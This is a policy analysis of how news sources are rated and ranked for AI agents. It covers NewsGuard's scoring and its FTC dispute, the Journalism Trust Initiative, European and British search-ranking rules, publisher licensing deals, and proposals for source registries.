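NewsGuard's weights can produce odd results. An outlet that failed only the two heaviest criteria would score 60 and count as credible with exceptions, even though it published a lot of false content. This may rarely happen, because such an outlet would probably also fail on headlines or corrections. It is more worrying that NewsGuard can rate a small site unreliable even if the site has never published anything false. Such a site would score 57.5 if it had issued no corrections, didn't disclose its viewpoint, and didn't name its owner, editor or writers.

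NewsGuard admits that highly professional outlets in dangerous places lose five points for withholding reporters' names to protect them, and calls this a weakness of its system. It also accepts that pass-or-fail marking makes some scores less precise, but says partial credit isn't feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites.

### How the Journalism Trust Initiative certifies a newsroom

The JTI covers how a newsroom works, not whether its stories are true. About 130 experts from media outlets, regulators, industry associations and digital platforms developed the standard in 2019. An outlet evaluates its own practices and can publish the results as a transparency report. If it wants a certificate, an independent organisation audits it.

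The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) says that more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries use the standard, that over 900 have published their transparency reports, and that "many" of those have gone on to seek certification. So nearly two thirds of the outlets haven't published a report, and a good number of the rest haven't been audited. An agent that treated participation as certification would trust newsrooms that no outsider had examined. The JTI's data would need to show which of the three stages each outlet had reached.

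In April 2025 the organisers asked technology companies to give certified outlets priority in search results, newsfeeds and recommendations. Reporters Without Borders' *RSF and over 190 media outlets worldwide urge tech giants* also suggested that platforms could pay those outlets. The signatories included Agence France-Presse, Radio France and the Spanish news agency EFE, but only two American outlets, the *Sopris Sun* and Houston City Beat, and no British ones.

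The signatories stood to gain from their request, so a platform would want independent evidence that certified outlets are more accurate than others. It would also have to decide how to treat good newsrooms that never applied, some of which may not have heard of the JTI, because a ranking boost for certified outlets pushes all others down. Donors pay for workshops and mentoring to help small newsrooms through the process, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. Certification would do less harm if platforms used it only as evidence in an outlet's favour and drew no conclusion from its absence.

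### Agreement and accuracy

Raters mostly agree with one another. In a 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues found a "high level of correspondence" between sets of ratings. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* describes later work by the researcher Lühring that adds to their results.

High agreement can still hide disagreement about the outlets that matter most. Suppose two raters score 100 outlets. Both give 90 points to the same 45 excellent outlets and 10 points to the same 45 terrible ones. They disagree about the other ten, and whenever one rater gives an outlet 70, the other gives it 30, with five outlets going each way. The average score is 50, and the correlation between the raters, where 1 means perfect agreement, is:

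r = (90 × 40² − 10 × 20²) / (90 × 40² + 10 × 20²) = 140,000 / 148,000 ≈ 0.95

The raters' scores look almost identical overall, but they differ on every disputed outlet. An agent needs little help judging the 90 outlets on which the raters agree, and more help with the ten in the middle, where models also struggle.

Even if raters agreed about every outlet, that wouldn't prove their ratings accurate, because raters can share errors, like the five certifiers in the earlier example. They may rely on the same fact-checks, or all give credit for named editors and published corrections, which are signs of reliability but don't guarantee it. A better test would be to have specialists check a random sample of claims from each outlet, with the outlet's name removed, and compare the results with the ratings. This would be expensive, and some claims would remain in dispute, but it would measure accuracy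 more directly.

Political bias is hard to measure for a similar reason. Lühring found that American outlets, especially right-leaning ones, consistently scored lower than outlets in other countries. The proposed explanation is that small, highly partisan sites tend to lack the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard rewards. Lühring found no systematic political lean among the sites NewsGuard leaves unrated.

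In its complaint, NewsGuard lists pairs of outlets in which the conservative one scores higher: Fox News over MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* over the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* over the *Daily Kos*. NewsGuard also says that within a few months one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of bias towards them.

This evidence doesn't settle whether the ratings are biased. A lower average for right-leaning outlets could come from biased analysts or from real differences in how the outlets work. A few well-chosen pairs can't rule out bias, and a company can receive complaints from both sides and still favour one. Comparing the gap between left and right on different criteria would help. Anyone can check whether a site published a correction last year, but deciding whether an article is "egregiously misleading" takes judgment. If right-leaning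 outlets did much worse on criteria that take judgment than on those anyone can check, that would suggest bias but not prove it.

### China Daily and Newsmax

In June 2026 the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, sharply criticized NewsGuard's ratings. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* reported that NewsGuard gives 44.5 points to China Daily, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department, and 20 to Newsmax, a conservative American network. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, also got 44.5, while One America News got 22.5 and The Federalist got 17.5.

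China Daily scored 24.5 points higher than Newsmax, and 22 of those points come from the criterion on false content, which China Daily passed and Newsmax failed. The weights also imply that both failed the 18-point criterion on responsible reporting, since no combination of passes that includes it adds up to either score.

The critics' best argument is about how NewsGuard made that decision. Matt Skibinski, its chief operating officer, told the Free Beacon that China Daily's false claims weren't frequent enough for the paper to fail. NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it, and Skibinski conceded that China's control of information may prevent such evidence from coming out. A government that jails witnesses and keeps out reporters can therefore raise its own newspaper's score. Skibinski argued that the alternative, guessing which claims are true, would be far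 worse.

Frequency is also a poor measure of harm. NewsGuard itself notes that China Daily has published misleading content denying considerable evidence of human rights abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Skibinski said the company doesn't rank false claims by significance, beyond separating them from minor slips such as a misspelt name. An outlet can therefore pass if it prints hundreds of accurate articles about trade and occasionally denies an atrocity. An agent that relied on that pass when answering a question about Xinjiang would be badly misled.

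The Newsmax decision was also open to dispute. One of NewsGuard's examples was an interview in which a safety consultant concluded from video that Renée Good had been driving straight at an immigration agent before her death in Minneapolis. Analyses by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* contradicted this. The newspapers may well be right, but NewsGuard marked Newsmax down partly because they read a video differently.

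NewsGuard had also made a mistake about the Free Beacon itself. In its label for the site, NewsGuard called an article about voter registration in medical software false and traced the claim to an April Fools' joke. The Free Beacon pointed to two web pages that supported its article. Skibinski removed the example but did not admit an error, and said it had never affected the site's score. The Free Beacon had enough reporters to contest the label, but a one-person site might not have been able to get it changed.

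NewsGuard's replies are somewhat persuasive. Skibinski accused the Free Beacon of cherry-picking, since Fox News and the *New York Post* score well above China Daily. NewsGuard also labels China Daily unreliable and warns readers to proceed with caution. The Free Beacon has an interest in the dispute too, because NewsGuard scores it 80 out of 100, with 12.5 points deducted for not disclosing its conservative perspective.

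How much the ranking matters depends on how an agent uses it. An agent that only allowed sources scoring at least 60 points would exclude both China Daily and Newsmax, so their order wouldn't matter. But an agent that weighted sources by score would give China Daily more than twice as much weight as Newsmax. The scores were not designed for such weighting. They record whether a source passes or fails on nine journalistic practices, which doesn't measure how likely a claim is to be true.

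Gene Hamilton of America First Legal, a conservative legal group, told the Free Beacon that not rating Chinese outlets at all would be better. That seems right for topics on which a government suppresses the evidence. NewsGuard already doesn't score satire sites and platforms, so it could add a category for outlets it can't assess. Agents could then treat China Daily like the state broadcaster described earlier, as evidence only of its government's position.

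### When the rater also sells to AI companies

In February 2023 NewsGuard began offering its ratings to AI companies in machine-readable form, and suggested using them in training. NewsGuard doesn't disclose its clients, so it is unclear how many companies use the ratings this way. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Washington Free Beacon that they don't train models on the data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't respond. Skibinski said that AI companies license only a subset about Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not the ratings of American news sites. NewsGuard says more broadly on its website that "top AI companies" use its data.

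These statements are compatible, but an outsider can't tell from them how much the ratings affect any chatbot. So far, no model is confirmed to have learned from NewsGuard to prefer China Daily to Newsmax. It could still happen, since Skibinski added that AI companies would be welcome to license everything.

NewsGuard also tests the companies it wants as customers. For its report *Top AI chatbots spread pro-China false claims 33 percent of the time*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tried ten false claims on 11 chatbots, which repeated them 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the Mandarin result to the heavy influence of Chinese state content on Mandarin-language websites, which is plausible and fits the weaker results in Hindi that Suzgun and colleagues found. But NewsGuard picked the claims and sells a product that is supposed to fix the problem, so it gains when chatbots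 do badly. Researchers with no product to sell should repeat such tests before anyone treats the percentages as typical.

NewsGuard's chatbot creates another conflict of interest because, according to Pew Research Center, the company shares revenue with the publishers whose articles the chatbot uses. Suppose the chatbot accepts sources that score at least 60, and a large newspaper's score falls from 62 to 57 because an analyst finds that it no longer names its editor. The newspaper would lose income and the chatbot would lose its reporting, so both the newspaper and NewsGuard would prefer the analyst to overlook the omission. The chatbot also competes with the AI companies that NewsGuard tests. This isn't evidence that anyone has changed a score for money, but a certifier in this position should at least separate its analysts from its sales staff and publish a list of its customers.

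The JTI has a different conflict of interest. Outlets can apply for grants towards the cost of an audit, which implies that they otherwise pay for it. An auditor paid by the newsrooms it examines has a reason to be lenient. Outside funding would weaken that incentive, though donors also have interests.

### The Federal Trade Commission dispute

The dispute began with advertising. Software places most online adverts, and an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to NewsGuard. No advertiser can inspect that many, so advertising agencies use lists and ratings to keep adverts off sites that might embarrass the brand. AI agents have much the same problem, and these agencies are so far the best example of intermediaries that apply someone else's ratings on a large scale.

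In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" that possibly broke competition law. President Trump made him chairman in January 2025. On 20 May the FTC issued a subpoena-like demand for records going back to 2018, including NewsGuard's methods, journalistic materials and communications. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages but objected to the demand's scope, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

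Meanwhile the FTC was reviewing a $13.5 billion merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. In June 2025 it proposed approving the merger if the new company agreed not to direct advertising based on publishers' political views, except at a client's request. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* reports that the final order of 26 September, issued after public comments, extended this condition to views about the "veracity of news reporting" and journalistic standards set by third parties. NewsGuard says the FTC made the change at the urging of Newsmax, which competes for advertising with outlets that NewsGuard rates higher.

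NewsGuard asked the FTC to withdraw the demand in January 2026 and sued on 6 February. It argued that the demand and the merger condition violated its constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for its journalism, and that the demand was also an unreasonable search.

The FTC rejected the January request in March. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson argued that the agency was investigating possible collusion and had sent demands to 17 organisations, many of which didn't rate news. He added that NewsGuard hadn't changed what it published and faced no penalty unless a court ordered it to comply. NewsGuard had already said that its legal expenses exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, but Ferguson dismissed this as a normal burden of being investigated.

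The breadth of the investigation counts in the FTC's favour. But Ferguson was ruling on an accusation about his own motives, so a finding in his own favour carries little weight. Being able to argue in court later offers some protection, though a small company may run out of money first.

On 15 April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and settled with them the same day. The FTC alleged that the agencies had worked through trade associations since 2018 to set a common "Brand Safety Floor", and that NewsGuard and others had used the label "misinformation" to cut off funding for disfavoured political views. Proskauer's *Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk* notes that the companies admitted no liability. Because they settled, no court has tested these claims at trial.

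The FTC then dropped its demand to NewsGuard, saying the settlements had resolved the issues behind it. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its position worse, because more agencies now had to limit their use of its ratings. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the FTC, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard could have asked again, but it appealed immediately. In May it asked for a faster hearing (Perlman, 2026, *NewsGuard Wants Appeal Over FTC 'Retaliation' Fast-Tracked*).

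The appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026. NewsGuard's lawyer argued that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private speakers, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges pressed the company on what harm the FTC had caused it. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

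In a similar case, another judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, had already blocked one of the FTC's 17 demands, which went to Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog. She wrote that government retaliation against people who take part in protected public debate "should alarm all Americans", according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. The FTC appealed but, after the April settlements, asked the court to dismiss the appeal. Media Matters objected that the agency seemed to be trying to avoid losing, according to MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters*.

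### What the orders stop agencies from doing

The orders restrict ad agencies, not NewsGuard or individual advertisers, and they don't ban ratings. The FTC's *Decision and Order* on Omnicom bars the company's media-buying units from relying on exclusion lists, inclusion lists or ratings that separate American publishers by political viewpoint, by judgments about whether their news is true, or by a third party's journalistic standards. Lists that target fraudulent content remain legal.

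An agency may still use such a list if a client expressly asks for it, but may not offer that client's list to anyone else. For example, a vitamin company that doesn't want its adverts beside articles about fake cancer cures can tell Omnicom to use NewsGuard's ratings, but Omnicom can't make those ratings its default. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* points out that advertisers therefore have to do more of the research themselves.

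Agencies must also report to the FTC how often each publisher appears on clients' exclusion lists based on political ideology. A monitor checks their compliance for five years, and the orders last for ten. The last of the six largest agencies, Havas, later accepted similar terms, according to the FTC.

Part of the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which covers WPP's media business, is an ordinary remedy for collusion. It forbids agreements with rival agencies to restrict business with a publisher over its news or commentary. If the biggest buyers all shared one blocklist, an outlet wrongly placed on it would lose most of its potential advertisers at once. Keeping the agencies' decisions independent reduces that risk. Similarly, if every AI agent used the same list, a source wrongly excluded would be unavailable to all of them.

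The rest of the order is harder to justify on those grounds, because it also limits how an agency uses ratings when the agency has made no agreement with its rivals. The order rules out standards set by third parties, so it restricts the use of the JTI's certificates as well as NewsGuard's scores, even though the JTI doesn't judge whether stories are true. It may also discourage clients from using exclusion lists, since a brand might not want its list counted in a report to a government agency that has publicly criticised such lists.

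### A powerful rater and a powerful government

A private rater like NewsGuard can gain reach without a public vote, and without most readers having heard of it, if just a few large intermediaries apply its judgments by default. The outlets it rates have little recourse if they disagree. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with low ratings, sued in 2023. According to NewsGuard, a federal court dismissed the case because it considered the ratings protected editorial opinion. That protection is right, since critics who could be sued over every harsh review would soon stop writing them. But once a customer feeds the scores into software, they work as rules, because the software applies them automatically and readers don't get to weigh them as opinions. Publishers need a way to appeal to someone outside the company, but NewsGuard's own editors and executives make the final decision.

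Government power has had the more visible effect so far. The FTC used its authority over a merger, and then a set of settlements, to limit how the six largest advertising agencies use news ratings. Even if its concern about collusion was sincere, the episode gives every other rater a reason to avoid giving low scores to outlets with allies in government. A certifier for AI agents would be vulnerable to the same pressure, because its biggest customers would be large technology companies that often need regulators' approval.

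Governments can also do damage by favouring a rater. NewsGuard received a $750,000 Pentagon contract in 2021, and after the Biden White House obtained safety commitments from AI companies in 2023, it sold audits to help them comply, the Washington Free Beacon reports. The report describes no case in which officials changed a rating. But a rater that depends on public contracts may hesitate to mark down an outlet its government likes, and its critics will suspect this even when the ratings are sound. (Some governments keep lists of their own, which a later section covers.)

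If the FTC's rule applied to AI agents, users could choose a certifier, but developers could not choose one for them. That would prevent a single certifier from becoming everyone's default. However, if users never chose one, their agents would rely on the source preferences that models pick up in training. Requiring developers to offer several certifiers and show users which one is active would limit any one certifier's power without leaving those users dependent on hidden preferences. The government also would not have to decide which judgments about the news are too political to use.

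## What disputes over search ranking show

Most agents find sources through a search engine, so its ranking shapes what they read even when no one certifies sources. Website owners have fought search companies over ranking for more than twenty years, and courts and regulators have tried several remedies.

### When a low rank becomes an exclusion

Few people scroll far through search results, so a low rank can keep most of them from seeing a page even though, unlike a blocklist, it leaves the page reachable. When the European Commission investigated Google's shopping results, it found that the ten results on the first page got about 95% of clicks on desktop computers, while the first result on the second page got about 1%. The Current reports that in a later case the Commission saw signs that Google had pushed some publishers' pages so far down that they were effectively invisible.

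An agent can remove the small remaining chance that a low-ranked page is read. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a new migraine drug is safe with warfarin. The search returns 40 pages and the agent opens the first five. A hospital pharmacist's page has the clearest warning and ranks fourth, so the agent reads it. Then the search company adjusts its formula and the page falls to sixth. A patient who scrolls will still find it, but the agent won't open it, whether it ranks sixth or fortieth. The scores of the fifth and sixth pages may differ only slightly, perhaps 71.2 against 71.1, but that difference determines whether the agent reads the pharmacist's warning.

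Agents often send several queries, which gives a page more chances. If the pharmacist's page has a 20% chance of reaching the top five for any one query, and the results are independent, then over four queries:

P(agent opens the page) = 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

If a demotion cuts the chance per query to 5%, the figure falls to about 19%. In practice, extra searches will help less than this, because a penalty on a site usually applies across queries, so the results aren't independent.

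The developer sets the cut-off and so shares responsibility for what it excludes. An agent could read 100 pages much faster than a person, and if it did, it would treat low-ranked sources better than human readers do. But reading more pages costs money and takes time, and in July ChatGPT's fast mode usually opened no pages.

### Whether a ranking can be neutral

In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines systematically exclude some kinds of site and give prominence to others, partly by design and partly by accident. *Searching Web Equality*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reported an estimate that the web then had some 800 million pages, of which no leading search engine indexed more than about 16%. Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that competition would fix this, because users can't tell what a search engine has left out. They wanted search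 companies to disclose how they index and rank pages. They accepted that disclosure might help spammers, but expected less harm once everyone knew each search engine's biases.

Others went further and called for "search neutrality", a legal duty on search engines to treat the websites they rank even-handedly. Websites such as Foundem, a British price-comparison service, complained that Google was so powerful that it should have to be neutral. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2011) responded that the idea mostly fails. His main objection is that search always involves guessing what different users want. Someone who types "jaguar" may want a car or a cat, and no order of results is right for both. A regulator needs an objective standard, so it would have to impose an idea of correct results that users didn't choose. Grimmelmann predicted that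 the neutrality rules proposed at the time would make results spammier, more confusing and less diverse.

Manne and Wright questioned whether biased search results are a market failure at all, since users who dislike one search engine's results can try another. This argument is reasonable for people who look at the results, but weaker for agents, because their users see an answer and rarely the list of pages it came from.

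Supporters of regulation have two good replies. First, a regulator can compare how a company treats its own services with how it treats similar services from rivals, as European regulators have done. This doesn't require a perfectly neutral ranking as a yardstick. Second, the legal scholars Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale proposed in 2008 that a public body could examine rankings in confidence, without publishing the formula.

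In *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann later argued that a search engine is better understood as an adviser to its user than as a passive conduit or an editor with opinions. He thinks those two views, which both appear in debates about Google, overlook the user. Advisers can honestly disagree about what is best, but one who recommends a worse page because its owner paid has betrayed the client. This seems the most useful standard for agents, because investigators can find out whether a developer let something other than the user's interests influence which pages an agent picked, even though nobody can prove that those pages were the best.

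### Ranking as opinion in American courts

American courts have mostly treated search companies as editors. Search King, an Oklahoma company, sold advertising links on websites with a high PageRank, a score that Google computed from the links pointing to a page. In 2002 Google cut Search King's own score, and the company sued for interference with its business. The court assumed for its ruling that Google had done this deliberately. Search King argued that PageRank was objective because a patented mathematical method produced it. In 2003 the court answered that although the method might be objective, the result was not, because every search engine weighs a page's importance differently. It held that the First Amendment protected a PageRank as an opinion that nobody could prove false, and it dismissed the case.

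In *Zhang v. Baidu*, eight New York writers and video producers who supported democracy in China alleged that Baidu, a Chinese search company, had excluded their work entirely from results shown in the United States, at the Chinese government's request. The court dismissed their case in 2014. It compared Baidu to a newspaper editor who decides which stories to run, and held that making Baidu include the work would force it to convey speech against its will. The court also noted that dissatisfied users could use other search engines.

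These are trial court rulings, and other judges don't have to follow them. Their reasoning would still make it hard for an excluded newspaper to sue a search company or a certifier in the United States, unless it could show something beyond an unfavourable assessment, such as fraud or collusion. The protection is valuable because a government that could order changes to a ranking could use that power against its critics. But the *Baidu* ruling relies partly on users being able to go elsewhere, and someone whose agent never mentions the democracy movement has little reason to look for another.

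### Google's own services in Europe

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service, without deciding which ranking was best. Google put its service in a prominent box at or near the top of its results, while its ranking algorithms could demote rival services. The highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the fine in September 2024. Its ruling depended on Google's unequal treatment of rivals, its dominance, and the importance of search traffic that rivals couldn't easily replace. The court did not rule that favouring one's own products is always illegal.

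The Commission left Google to design its own remedy. Google let rival services bid for places in the shopping box, and its own service bid alongside them as a separate unit. Rivals complained that they had to pay for visibility they had lost through Google's misconduct.

The EU then adopted a more direct rule in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for the largest online platforms. Since March 2024 it has barred Google from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from others. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google had broken this rule in its treatment of flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results, games and, again, comparison shopping. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the fine for the search case was €460 million, or 0.13%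 of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that Google's fines that day totalled €890 million.

Under the new law, the European Commission took about 28 months from opening proceedings to a decision, compared with more than six years in the shopping case. But comparison shopping was still on the list nine years after the Commission first ordered Google to stop. A fine of 0.13% of turnover probably won't change that by itself, so more depends on the order to end the practice and on the periodic penalties the Commission can add if Google doesn't comply.

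### Borrowed reputation

A second European case is closer to the problem of certifying sources. Some companies place their content on a respected website so that it ranks higher than it would on its own. For example, a newspaper may host a section of discount coupons, or a university's website may carry casino reviews. In March 2024 Google introduced a policy against this practice, which it calls "site reputation abuse." Its reviewers could demote the offending section by hand, through a "manual action."

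Publishers objected to Google's anti-spam policy, saying that sponsored sections and product reviews with paid links are ordinary sources of income. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was treating publishers fairly. The Commission said the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", as quoted in JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google replied that the policy was a necessary defence against spam.

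Google offered to change its site reputation abuse policy in May 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026), and announced its new approach in August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that since 30 August, manual actions under the policy have had no effect on searches in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. The policy still applies elsewhere, so the same page can rank higher in Berlin than in Boston. An agent's answer may therefore depend on where it searches from.

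Google says in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that in Europe it may separate a section from the rest of its site instead of demoting it, so that over time the section ranks on its own. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that a demotion pushes a page below the place it would otherwise earn, whereas separation only removes the help it got from its host. A coupon page might rank equally low under either method, but a product review that people find useful could recover under separation.

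The Commission welcomed the change and will monitor how Google applies it, according to InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026). The Commission had aimed to finish the case within 12 months, according to SBC News (2025), but appears not to have formally closed it by early December.

An agent that trusts everything at a university's address would also trust the casino reviews published there, so Google was right that the host's reputation shouldn't cover them. But Google didn't need to penalise the section. Certifying sections of a site separately would work like Google's European approach, because certifiers wouldn't have to mark down the newsroom for what the advertising department publishes.

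### Britain's fair-ranking rules

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has written the most detailed rules so far. Its *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 17 June 2026, requires Google to rank unpaid results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has another commercial arrangement with it, has kept its content out of Google's AI features, or has exercised legal rights against it. Google must also judge its own services by the same criteria as equivalent services, but is exempt for up to six months while it tests a new feature.

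The other duties depend on what has happened to the publisher:

| Event | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| Google plans a change that publishers can respond to | Explain it publicly at least 30 business days ahead |
| Google plans another significant change that it can explain | Explain it publicly at least 15 business days ahead |
| A publisher challenges a manual action | Give a substantive reply, normally within 14 business days |
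| Google manually removes a publisher from its index | Also offer a way to settle the dispute outside the ordinary complaints process |
| At least 50 publishers send feedback on a change within 30 business days | Pass the details to the CMA within 15 business days |

The rules take effect on 17 December 2026, so nobody knows yet how well they work, but some weaknesses are already visible. Several businesses asked the CMA to define "objective" by standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) says the plain meaning is clear enough. Grimmelmann's objection applies here, because two honest engineers could disagree about which page is most relevant. The list of forbidden considerations is much easier to enforce, because the CMA can check whether Google used a publisher's advertising spending without deciding where the publisher should rank.

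The threshold of 50 publishers for triggering a report favours large companies. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* count each brand or site separately, even when they share an owner. A newspaper group with 50 local titles could trigger a report on its own, while an independent medical journal would have to find 49 others. The feedback process also excludes publishers whose only complaint is that they now rank below a competitor.

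The dispute mechanism is for publishers that Google has manually excluded from its index. Publishers that Google has demoted can only ask it to reconsider. That distinction makes some sense for human readers, who can look further down the page. But for an agent that opens only the first five results, a fall from fourth to sixth has the same effect as removal. The pharmacist in the earlier example would still be unable to take her case to an outside body.

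### AI-written answers

The British rules also cover how Google ranks and presents sources in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. The CMA expects them to apply to further AI features that Google builds into search. They don't apply to other companies' products, such as ChatGPT, or to Google's separate Gemini assistant, which the CMA left out when it decided which Google services to regulate. So two agents could choose sources in the same way while only one has a duty to be fair.

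Most complaints about AI answers have been about payment and consent more than the choice of sources. Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in the United States in September 2025, alleging that Google required it to supply content for AI summaries in order to appear in search. In December 2025 the Commission opened a competition investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content for AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. Its July 2026 decision on self-preference doesn't cover AI Overviews, as Rijo notes.

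A publisher that refuses AI companies access to its content can affect which sources people see, as with the medical journal that blocks OpenAI's crawler. According to the CMA, a separate British rule from 3 June 2026 requires Google to let publishers withhold content from its generative AI and forbids it from ranking them lower for doing so. Google must also take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and to give them figures on how users engage with it. A publisher could use those figures to notice that it had disappeared from AI answers, which it can't easily learn from its own website.

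### Whether licensing deals buy citations

AI companies also pay some publishers for content, and a deal could increase how often a publisher is cited. The company might favour its partners, or it might have their full text while other publishers block its crawler. Favouring partners would betray the user by Grimmelmann's standard, but having better access to their text would not. Better access could still tilt answers towards publishers that made deals.

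Some evidence suggests that companies have considered favouring partners. In 2024 Adweek reported that OpenAI had offered publishers priority placement in ChatGPT's answers if they became partners. OpenAI disputed parts of the report, and an offer doesn't show that any publisher received the placement.

It is unclear from the citation counts whether OpenAI's deals with publishers affect how often it cites them. In Yang's data, OpenAI cited its partners Reuters and the Associated Press heavily but its partner Le Monde hardly at all. News agencies supply much of the world's breaking news, so they might rank highly without a deal, and Le Monde may be cited less because it publishes mostly in French.

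A publisher's deal with an AI company doesn't guarantee accurate citation either. In March 2025 Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of whether eight AI search tools could identify the articles that excerpts came from. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner, Hearst, had a partnership with OpenAI. The test didn't measure which outlets the tools prefer when several cover the same story.

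Researchers could separate a deal's effect from an outlet's general popularity by comparing citations before and after the deal, in assistants with and without it:

effect of deal = (change in share at the partner) − (change in share elsewhere)

Suppose an outlet's share of ChatGPT's news citations rises from 2% to 5% after a deal with OpenAI, while its share in assistants whose developers have no deal with it rises from 2% to 3%. The deal's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or two percentage points. To tell whether favouritism or access caused this, researchers would also need similar outlets that let OpenAI's crawler in without a deal. If those outlets gained just as much after opening their sites, access would explain the increase. The method would fail if OpenAI signed deals mainly with outlets it already expected to cite more.

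Britain has partly settled whether Google may consider AI licensing deals when it ranks publishers. Some respondents asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to forbid this explicitly, and the CMA replied that its rule already covered the factors they had raised. Extending the ban to other companies' agents would be sensible, because a user who asks about a drug cannot tell that the cited newspaper is also a business partner of the agent's developer.

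### Which remedies have worked

Ranking policy has changed fastest under the threat of a large fine. A breach of the EU's Digital Markets Act can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, and Google changed its treatment of pages that rank on their host site's reputation about nine months after the Commission began investigating. Bans on self-preference address a real abuse, and regulators can test for compliance, but Google's record on comparison shopping suggests that regulators need to enforce the bans repeatedly.

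Complaint routes are harder to judge. Site owners could already ask Google to reconsider manual actions, and this didn't settle the dispute with publishers. In August Google added outside mediation for eligible sites in Europe, but it is too new to have a record. Advance notice would probably help with changes that publishers can respond to, such as a new rule about sponsored sections, but it does much less for a publisher that can't change what the new formula penalises.

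People can only challenge a decision if they know the reasons for it, and companies seldom volunteer them. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* observes that platforms rarely discuss how their algorithms hold users' attention unless courts or regulators make them. But publishing an entire ranking formula can help people manipulate the rankings, as happened with PageRank. Google's founders described the method in 1998, and a browser toolbar later showed each page's score out of ten. Anyone could see that links raised a page's rank, so people began to buy and sell links. Search King's business depended on those public scores.

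Critics of a search ranking and people trying to manipulate it need the same information. If a company reveals that it gives articles with a named author ten extra points, a critic can show that the rule penalises an engineer who has to stay anonymous, but a propagandist can also invent a name in seconds. Disclosure does the most damage when a signal is easy to fake, and little when the only way to satisfy the rule is to do better work. If a ranking rewarded outlets whose past claims had proved true, a publisher trying to exploit it would have to publish true claims, at least for a while.

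The CMA's compromise follows a similar logic. Google must explain the purpose of a change to its key ranking criteria, but not the "proxy signals" it uses to measure them. It can also withhold details that would help people manipulate results. For example, it might say that it wants to reward original reporting without revealing how it identifies such reporting. If Google withholds commercially sensitive information about a change, it must tell the CMA what it left out and why.

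Critics therefore depend on the regulator for part of the evidence. They can recover some of it by sending an agent the same questions every week and recording which sources it opens and cites. A sudden fall in citations of one newspaper would show up even if the formula stayed secret. Agent developers could make this monitoring much easier by letting researchers see the pages the agent found but didn't open.

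## Central registries and approved lists

A central registry would assess sources against published criteria and decide explicitly which are acceptable. A search company rarely has to make that decision explicitly, and a publisher that disappears from its results may never learn why.

### How a registry would work

Most detailed designs so far are for registries of AI agents rather than sources, but many of the same mechanisms would work for sources. One such source might be a hospital pharmacy that publishes advice on drug interactions and wants agents to use it.

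A pharmacy applies to the registry, proves that it controls its domain name, and states which part of its site and which subjects it wants covered. The registry's published criteria for medicines might require a named pharmacist to check every page and the pharmacy to correct documented errors within a week. An assessor reads a random sample of pages, interviews staff, and sends the pharmacy a draft assessment so that it can point out mistakes before the registry decides.

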